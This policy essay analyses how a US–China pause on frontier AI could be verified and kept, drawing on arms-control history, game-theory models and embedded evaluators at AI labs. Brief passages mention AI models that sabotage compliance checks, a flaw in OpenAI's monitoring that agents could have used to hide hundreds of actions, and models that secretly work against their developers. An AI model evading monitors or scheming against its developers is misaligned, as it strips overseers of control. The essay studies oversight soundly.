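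Inspectors of AI would have less time. If training methods improve threefold a year, the rate behind MIRI's proposed research ban, a run that needs 10,000 chips for three days today would need only about 40 after five years, which is how long Harack and colleagues' plan might take. The ban is meant to keep forbidden clusters large enough to find, but satellites and power meters can't detect new ideas for training methods.

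## Can each side check the other's research without exposing its secrets?

MIRI's draft treaty bans some research because better training methods would soon make its limits on chips useless. To enforce such a ban, the United States and China would each have to check what the other's scientists were working on. Research leaves much less evidence than a data centre does, and the records that could show a laboratory is complying are often the ones it most wants to keep secret.

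### Why research is harder to watch than chips

Many good research ideas need very little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's 2025 analysis of the training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had been developed with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can do that much computation in less than four days. MIRI's draft would let owners keep 16 H100s without declaring them and train below 10²² FLOP without approval, so experiments of this size would fall under both limits. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

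Researchers also need larger experiments, which are easier to spot. Many methods that do well in small tests fail in large ones, and several of the most important methods have benefits that depend on scale. A secret team with eight chips could collect promising ideas, but it would not know which ones improved a frontier model until it tried them on a much bigger cluster.

Ideas also travel with people, since a new training method may amount to a few lines of code. Permitted and banned research can also look alike. Engineers who study how to run an approved model more cheaply may learn something that makes training cheaper too. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can measure uranium enrichment, which must be much higher for weapons than for power stations. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations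 leave no such physical trace.

Automation makes secret research harder to find but may make declared research easier to watch. Once AI can do the work of human experts, a hidden project needs only chips and a capable model, not a team of rare specialists who might reveal it. In a declared laboratory, inspectors could record everything an AI agent does, and Scher expects fewer moral and legal objections to that than to recording a person.

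### Twenty-eight ways to look

Scher lists 28 mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for watching declared laboratories, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for preventing the spread of methods and capable models.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. The American Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for informants and their families. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, though secret AI projects would leave less physical evidence than nuclear programmes do.

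Search warrants could help because researchers usually keep records of their experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. No member has used that right, so the convention is weak evidence that governments would use a similar one against a nuclear-armed rival.

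In declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible breaches. Inspectors would need to know that the AI had seen everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the check itself.

Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on monitored chips, to confirm that it used only methods that were already known or had no bearing on frontier AI. A secret team that invented a banned method on eight hidden chips would need a bigger cluster to exploit it, and could not use it in a large declared data centre without disguising it. The check fails if a government also has a large hidden data centre, and outsiders can't yet rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

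Governments could start using whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed declarations by employees fairly quickly. Methods for checking what chips are doing need much more development, and so do methods for proving which data a developer used to train a model. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression. Monitoring software on researchers' computers could obviously be misused this way.

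Scher guesses that the criminal penalties and social stigma of a research ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. On MIRI's numbers, better methods cut the compute needed for a given model a hundredfold in a little over four years. If progress were proportional to effort, the same reduction would take about 42 years with a tenth of the effort. But a government running a secret programme would not enforce the ban against its own researchers. A ban could therefore slow companies and academics a great deal while doing little about the cheating that a rival government fears most.

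### Inspectors inside the laboratory

In August 2026 Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposed a simpler method called whole-lab inspection. In their AI Frontiers article, they argued that a slowdown needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of security but could not change anything.

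Companies already collect most of this information. They keep logs of their experiments, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for possible breaches, starting with the jobs that used the most compute and checking whether each was capabilities research. Governments could also have companies limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or restrict post-training to approved subjects such as safety and medicine.

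Whole-lab inspection could also help enforce a delay before internal use, which power meters cannot do. An inspector who can read a finished model's instructions and output can usually tell whether the lab is using it to serve customers or to design its successor.

Choussat and Khoja conclude that only political will is missing. They expect governments to object that rival inspectors would learn trade secrets, but they argue that these secrets leak anyway. Staff change employers and describe breakthroughs in company chat, spies can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can get in through networking software or compromised hardware. On this view, a country that admitted inspectors would lose few secrets that were not already leaking.

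### When proof of compliance gives too much away

Arms-control history suggests that the risk of exposing secrets is a serious obstacle. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states usually fail to limit their weapons because inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating often reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

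Their model shows how much inspection the first requirement demands. Suppose that in each period a cheat's secret work succeeds with probability λ, and that inspectors detect unsuccessful work with probability τ. Success is worth G, the work costs k, and the cheat loses S if the deal collapses. Leaving out a small discount for delay, compliance is better when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The term in square brackets is the chance that the deal ends, either because the secret work succeeds and becomes obvious or because inspectors catch it first. Suppose G is 30, k is 0.2 and S is 4. If the work has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need a 29 per cent chance of detecting it. If AI doubles the chance of success to 10 per cent, they need a 67 per cent chance of detecting it, which requires seeing far more of the laboratory.

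Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing more than the host can safely allow. If no level of openness meets both conditions, a deal is impossible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse when inspectors must look closely and when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI research has both problems. Inspectors must look closely because banned work is small, easy to move and similar to permitted work, and the code that proves a company avoided a banned method also reveals the methods it did use. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be more dangerous for states that control the press and keep the relevant sites under military control. Beijing might therefore fear inspectors more than Washington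 would, though American laboratories that do classified work would have a similar problem.

Iraq shows that a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons, and that its rival may misread why. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could endanger Saddam himself, because the office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A government that closed an AI laboratory to inspectors could likewise be protecting a secret project or only its training methods, and its rival might assume it was hiding a project.

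Each side may also want to hide its weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few arms it had, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection. Chinese developers might not want American inspectors to see how much they depend on smuggled chips or on answers copied from American models.

Choussat and Khoja claim that secrets leak anyway, which implies that verification and secrecy conflict only mildly. This is persuasive for ideas that many employees know, but leakage is far from complete. American companies are spending heavily to prevent distillation, and Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect its model weights. Rival inspectors with access to every log would get a complete, current account of work that spies now see only in part.

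Inspectors would also learn how to attack a laboratory. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if China or the United States refused access or later withdrew it, the other could still slow its rival by sabotaging chip suppliers or secretly corrupting training runs. Records of code and chip use would be very useful for planning such an attack, so the threat of sabotage gives each government a reason to keep the other's inspectors out.

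They also cite the years in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. But the superpowers accepted inspections only after negotiators narrowed them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either. The INF Treaty followed after the United States proposed monitoring a single production site with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspecting a whole lab is much closer to the failed proposal than to monitoring one site with a sensor.

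Greater fear of an AI race could still make inspection acceptable, as Choussat and Khoja hope. In Coe and Vaynman's model, S is larger when the outcome without a deal is worse. If S doubled from 4 to 8 in the example with a 10 per cent chance of success, the required chance of detection would fall from 67 to 28 per cent, so two governments that feared a race could settle for less intrusive checks.

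### Revealing less

Scher's automated code review could work like the missile sensor, examining everything but reporting only whether it had found a breach. Both governments would have to trust the software, and it would need an exact definition of banned research to apply. Scher leaves that definition open, and a vague one would create doubtful cases that human inspectors would have to settle by reading the code.

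Companies have begun to let outsiders study data without reading all of it. Anthropic gave teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR a privacy-preserving tool, which they used to analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude. This is encouraging, but Anthropic supplied both the data and the tool, and no rival government would accept that arrangement.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it would remove the need to trust the owner. A developer might use one to prove that a training run followed the rules while keeping its code and data private. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that such proofs took too much computing power for most uses in AI.

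Governments could also build AI data centres away from military sites and from data centres that do other work, as Scher and Thiergart advise, so that inspectors would see less that is unrelated to the treaty. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to plan for it before construction, because data centres are hard to move.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything but report only whether each country was complying. Both countries would have to believe it was impartial, and spies would target it. METR, which holds confidential information from several AI companies, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate that held both countries' best research would attract much more capable attackers.

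### Embedded evaluators

American AI companies are already testing inspection from the inside, though without a foreign rival involved. Bank regulators have long placed staff inside large banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Both groups work for regulators with legal powers, whereas AI companies invite their evaluators and set the terms.

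In September, Amodei promised to give evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

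Earlier evaluators had much less freedom. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. That summer OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research study its internal monitoring for three weeks. They found several flaws, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

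The table compares that exercise with two later agreements and whole-lab inspection. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Arrangement | Evaluators | What they can see | Limits on access | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorted on site, with devices that could not leave | A broad public summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
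| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings Anthropic cannot veto, with redactions METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six, for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | No internal chat, and only approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
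| Whole-lab inspection, proposed | No number proposed | Messages, work logs, code and records of chip use | Read-only access | Breaches, to a rival government |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September promises, but it excludes model architecture. METR could judge whether Anthropic's models were dangerous without seeing their architecture. A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would restrict new model designs, so a Chinese inspector checking compliance would need to see the architecture.

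METR's terms are also better than those of other evaluators. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

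OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi welcomes the work but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

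Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the restrictions on conversation. She told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage whistleblowers, whom Scher considers among the best sources of evidence.

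Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in before the company fired him, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That is reasonable for a trial, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant those requests, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property.

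Evaluators with full access would still struggle with the volume of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. AI could help evaluators read the records, but they would have to trust its judgement, as the investigators of the July break-in did when they used one of the models involved.

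Companies restrict evaluators largely because they fear that the evaluators' staff could take secrets to competitors. thezvi observed in December that even a well-meaning laboratory has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access risky. Anthropic and OpenAI chose evaluators that wanted to make their models safer, and still withheld architecture or internal messages from them. Inspectors from a rival government would need more access, and companies would trust them less.

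Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. A law could give them the same legal security as bank examiners, so that a company could not narrow their access when it became inconvenient. It would also let American officials learn which records prove compliance and which details they can safely redact, before they negotiated the same questions with China.

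## Why might a promise that can be checked still be broken?

A slowdown agreed between two countries could end in three ways. A country could cheat in secret. It could withdraw openly because it expected to gain more by leaving than by staying. Or its policy could change at home, because a new government took office or the existing one changed its mind. Verification deals only with secret cheating. Even if inspectors could see every training run and research log in both countries, they could only report that a country had left the agreement, not make it stay.

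### The commitment problem

Political scientists have studied broken promises mainly to explain war. War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement because of a commitment problem, meaning that one of them would have a reason to break the deal later.

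Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Repeated meetings do not help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

A rising power creates the same difficulty more slowly. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be much stronger and would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have avoided war by promising restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. The weakening state attacks, in Fearon's words, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". In this account neither government lies, each understands the other's motives perfectly, and only their relative power changes.

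Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change must be. Let d be the fraction of the disputed prize that a war would destroy, and D the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the weakening state fights now when

D(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift in power rules out a deal only if it raises the rising state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same pattern in civil wars, in coups and in domestic politics, where one Congress cannot bind the next.

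If only one country built superintelligence, it could become so powerful that others could no longer punish it for breaking earlier promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, puts the chance that such a country would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 per cent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how a country with powerful AI might make its promises of restraint believable, partly to reduce the risk that rivals would start a preventive war.

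### A pause that never starts

A small example shows how the problem can prevent a pause. Countries A and B have equally advanced AI today, and each can see everything the other does. A year of pause is worth 3 to each, because both use existing AI while researchers make the next models safer. In a race, the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 4. If either country races this year, the other follows at once, so each has an even chance of winning and gets 2 on average. But B will have new chip factories next year, and it will certainly win if it resumes development then.

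| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause for two years | 6 | 6 |
| Both race from the start | 2 | 2 |
| Both pause for a year, then B resumes | −1 | 11 |

Both countries prefer a two-year pause to a race. Next year, however, B will get a payoff of 3 by continuing the pause or 8 by resuming, so it will resume. A can foresee this and expects −1 from pausing and 2 from racing, so it races. Both countries end up with 2 instead of 6 because B cannot commit now to continuing the pause. Better inspection would not help, since neither country is hiding anything.

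The one-shot race model leaves out the possibility that a country's incentives change after it makes a promise. Suppose countries A and B face a trust dilemma this year, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but next year B will do better by racing whatever A does. The American and Chinese governments could each fear being in A's position. Washington might worry about Chinese chip factories, and Beijing about American AI that automates research.

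Pausing can be A's better choice even if A is unsure that B will keep its promise. If A thinks B will keep it with probability p, pausing is worth 3 + 3p − 4(1 − p) to A, which is more than racing is worth when p is above three sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

Powell's condition implies that the size of the shift also matters. Suppose resuming next year gives B a chance w of winning, rather than a certain win. If w is below 58 per cent, B keeps the pause. Between 58 and 75 per cent, B resumes, but A still gains by pausing first, because a safe year is worth more to A than the drop in its chance of winning. Above 75 per cent, A races at once. A pause is therefore easier to start while capabilities improve gradually than when one more step might decide the race.

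### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once stopped testing without a treaty. On 22 August 1958, the day after Soviet and Western scientists finished a report on how to detect tests, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, record that all three countries carried out last-minute tests before talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

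The promise not to test nuclear weapons became looser over time. In 1959 Washington extended its halt to the end of December, and Moscow pledged not to test until another country did, according to TIME. When the extension was about to expire, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

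On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later and carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including one with the force of 58 million tons of TNT. Washington had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand through intelligence channels, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Much of the American debate over the moratorium had been about the danger of secret Soviet tests. Critics had developed elaborate theories of how the Soviet Union might conduct them, and American intelligence had last assessed that possibility in April (CIA, 1961). Instead, the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) concluded that Moscow had probably decided to do so in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months. The main reasons it gave were that the Soviet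 armed forces wanted data, above all for missile defences, and that the Kremlin wanted to look strong during the Berlin crisis.

The United States had prepared less. It resumed underground tests in mid-September but needed until late April 1962 to begin testing in the atmosphere. In his speech *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen, and he promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

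Inspectors might have noticed the Soviet preparations, but the moratorium did not forbid them. A pause in AI training could leave the same gap. A country could obey it while building data centres, collecting data and planning its next model, and then resume with a head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar risk if governments enforce limits through chips. A country that had secretly learned to disable the limits could leave the agreement openly and gain a lead while its rival was still unlocking its chips.

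The case only partly fits the commitment problem. The Soviet Union expected to gain from resuming nuclear tests, and the United States needed months to catch up. But Kennedy judged that the tests had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, though another series might. A government may therefore abandon restraint for a modest military gain if it also has a political reason to do so.

### Leaving openly

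The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. It was of "unlimited duration", but either government could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. President George W. Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. A missile-defence test had succeeded just over a week earlier (PBS, 2001).

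The United States accused nobody of cheating when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its withdrawal broke no rule. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, officials held a ceremony at Fort Greely in Alaska for the start of work on silos for interceptor missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Preparatory work there had begun the year before, and the site would have been legal under the treaty if the United States had used it only for testing.

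Russia had tried to deter the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty. According to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), Russia's parliament declared in April 2000 that an American withdrawal would entitle Russia to leave START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew anyway, and Russia abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect.

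Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake, but said that Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences and that its security was not at risk. A treaty can end quietly if the other side has something else to rely on. A country that had stopped building frontier AI because of a treaty might have much less to rely on.

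### When a new government disagrees

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed even though its inspections were working. Iran limited its uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The limits lengthened its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

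On 8 May 2018 President Trump, who had campaigned against the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, withdrew the United States from it and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in mid-2019. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that Iran needed one or two weeks to produce enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon.

Fearon's theory is a poor explanation for the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, because it assumes that governments' motives stay the same. Americans had elected a president who valued the same deal differently. Iran had not suddenly become stronger, and the United States had not found a way to win. The theory better fits one objection from the deal's critics, who feared that Iran would grow stronger once some of the main limits lapsed after 10 to 15 years.

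Legal form gave little protection in either case. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty but never voted on the Iran deal, and presidents withdrew the United States from both.

### A ban that lasted

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, has lasted for more than 60 years. Its members can withdraw with only three months' notice, but none of the three has done so.

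One reason the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty held is that it required the superpowers to give up little. They could still develop weapons through underground tests, which remained legal and soon became routine. Neither could have won the arms race by resuming atmospheric tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 that the country needed to test in every environment, but they accepted the treaty after the White House agreed to their conditions for continued testing and better monitoring.

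The United States also stayed ready to resume testing. Kennedy's (1963) *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* had ruled out another indefinite moratorium that January. After the signing, the government set up a programme to preserve the equipment and skills for atmospheric tests. This reduced what the Soviet Union could gain from a surprise exit, but it also shows that some form of standby was possible, although Kennedy had said it was not.

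The treaty also reduced radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests, which harmed both populations. An American government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. Kennedy sought support from senators in both parties, which helped the treaty outlive his administration.

The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated small breaches of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Their underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, but an understanding spared both governments public criticism over possible violations (National Security Archive, 2013). The treaty also survived years of atmospheric testing by China and France, because neither was close to overtaking the superpowers.

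The nearest AI equivalent is the lowest step of Amodei's ladder, a ban on help with biological weapons, which would probably last because it requires countries to give up little. A halt to frontier training would require them to give up much more. A country could also lose far more if an outsider kept going, as France and China did in the 1960s, because followers in AI can catch up within months.

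### How quickly American AI policy changes

Beijing would have recent reasons to doubt an American promise about AI. The table shows four restrictions that Washington relaxed or dropped.

| Restriction | Introduced | Relaxed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and their safety test results | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | April 2025 | July 2025 |
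| Chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 are off limits to China | October 2022 | December 2025 |
| Foreigners may not use Anthropic's Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 |

President Biden introduced the reporting rule by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The rule was modest, since it required companies to report information but did not limit what they trained. The FRONTIER Act would restore part of the rule.

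Elections do not explain the other reversals. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then decided to allow them three months later. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Since November 2026 Washington has been tightening controls again, this time on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Companies also change course, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

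None of these measures was a promise to China, and the government had reasons to revise some of them. An agreement with Beijing would attract more attention and be harder to abandon. The chip reversals are still a reason for concern, because the same officials might have to enforce a joint limit on compute while American companies pressed them to relax it.

A long pause would have to survive several elections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the timetable of the AI Futures Project's Plan A as an agreement in 2029, a pause from 2035 and a restart in 2040. That five-year pause is longer than the couple of years Semafor reported. Americans would choose a president in 2032 and again in 2036, and either winner could leave the agreement. China has no competitive elections, but it could still break its promise, because a leader can reverse his own policy. Khrushchev was in power both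 when the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and when it resumed.

### The case for a pause that can be reversed

Governments can often agree on a reversible measure when they cannot agree on a binding one. Eisenhower offered his one-year halt a day after the scientists reported. Negotiators then met 353 times in Geneva over more than three years without agreeing on a permanent ban. The reversible halt stopped American, Soviet and British tests for almost three years.

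Some of those tests were only postponed. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, compared with 231 atmospheric tests by all three countries in the six years from 1953 to 1958. A similar burst could follow an AI pause. But a delay is more useful in AI than in nuclear testing if researchers use the time to make the next models safer.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will prefer a deal they can leave if their view of AI's risks changes, and are more likely to break one they can't. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Without the power to shut down each other's chips, great powers would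 comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke admits that reputation may count for less if countries with advanced AI no longer need to trade.

Shared danger could hold a deal together without any of this. In the example of A and B, suppose racing next year has a chance q of causing a disaster worth −20 to each country. Resuming is then worth 8 − 28q to B, so B keeps the pause if it believes q is above about 18 per cent. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble cooperating if each wanted to hold back whenever the other did. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to enforce the deal against others. It also warns that a long conflict between the United States and China could make cooperation impossible even if both feared AI.

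In Gan's model, mutual restraint can be in both countries' interest without an outside enforcer if the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Mutual racing is also stable, so governments could still fail to reach the better outcome. The worked example also keeps each country's values fixed, so it doesn't account for a new government that fears AI less than the old one.

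The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a stronger claim, that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other. It argues instead for rules that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. Such rules may well last, but they would not slow frontier AI. The claim about suspicion is too strong, since A in the example would pause whenever it thought B had more than a 43 per cent chance of keeping its promise, even if it thought B was more likely to break it.

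A pause that rests on fear could weaken if safety research succeeds. Suppose the danger is 25 per cent when A and B stop, and a year of research cuts it to 10 per cent. B would have kept the pause at 25 per cent, but at 10 per cent resuming is worth 5.2 to B, compared with 3 for waiting, so it resumes. A could foresee this and still choose to pause, because its total would be −2.6, compared with −3.5 for racing immediately at the higher risk. If the danger did not fall and B resumed anyway, A would get −5 and would have done better to race. When a rival will probably abandon a pause, the value of pausing therefore depends on how much safer researchers can make AI before the rival resumes.

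## How much warning would a broken pause give?

If one country breaks a pause, the other can still protect itself, provided it learns of the breach early enough. Breakout time is how long a country would need to get from the permitted level of AI to the forbidden one. The response window is what remains of that time once the rival has detected the breach. In that window, the rival has to check the evidence, decide what to do and restart its own AI development. A pause is safe only if the rival can do all this before the cheat's lead becomes decisive.

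### From breach to response

Suppose, for illustration, that the forbidden model takes 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and that one country has hidden a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 250,000 H100 chips do at 40 per cent of peak speed. Training would take 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 1.9 years. Suppose also that the other country needs six months to find the cluster, one month to decide on a response and two months to restart.

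| Situation | Breakout time | Response window | Restart compared with the end of the secret run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 1.9 years (22.8 months) | 16.8 months | 13.8 months before |
| Training methods three times as efficient | 0.63 years (7.6 months) | 1.6 months | 1.4 months after |
| The same, with twice as many hidden chips | 0.32 years (3.8 months) | None | 5.2 months after |

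By MIRI's figures, ordinary progress triples efficiency in a year, so a margin of more than a year could disappear within a year. A cluster of 250,000 chips would also be hard to hide. With 100,000 chips, about the most that outsiders might fail to detect, the first run would take 4.8 years, or 1.6 years if it started after the efficiency gain.

After restarting, the second country would still have to train its own model. If it had ten times as many chips as the hidden cluster, this would take about three weeks with the better methods. It would then have the model two months after the cheat in the second case and six months after in the third. Chips would probably limit such a restart more than electricity would. Epoch AI concluded that the same would be true, at least for a while, of an all-out American national project.

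Detection helps most while the secret training run is still under way. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that a system that finds the run only after the cheating side has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants evidence from chips during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both governments have agreed on beforehand.

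One month is probably too little time for a decision. Instruments can estimate the chance that a secret run is under way, but officials must decide how much doubt to accept, and Daley expects opponents of a deal to exploit any that remains. If a country resumes openly, its rival does not need the six months for detection, but the country can delay its announcement until it has finished preparing, as Moscow did in 1961.

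Daley also considers a weaker bargain, in which Washington and Beijing would declare large training runs in advance without promising to limit them. The bargain suits two countries that expect any lead to be temporary, but a country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival notice.

### Why the time shrinks even if nobody cheats

Warning time can also shrink while both countries keep every promise. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of a leader and a follower. Both pause just after AI has automated the engineering side of AI research, when the follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and that learning closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The number of chips doubles every six months, and research runs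 twice as fast with four times as many chips, so research capacity doubles every year.

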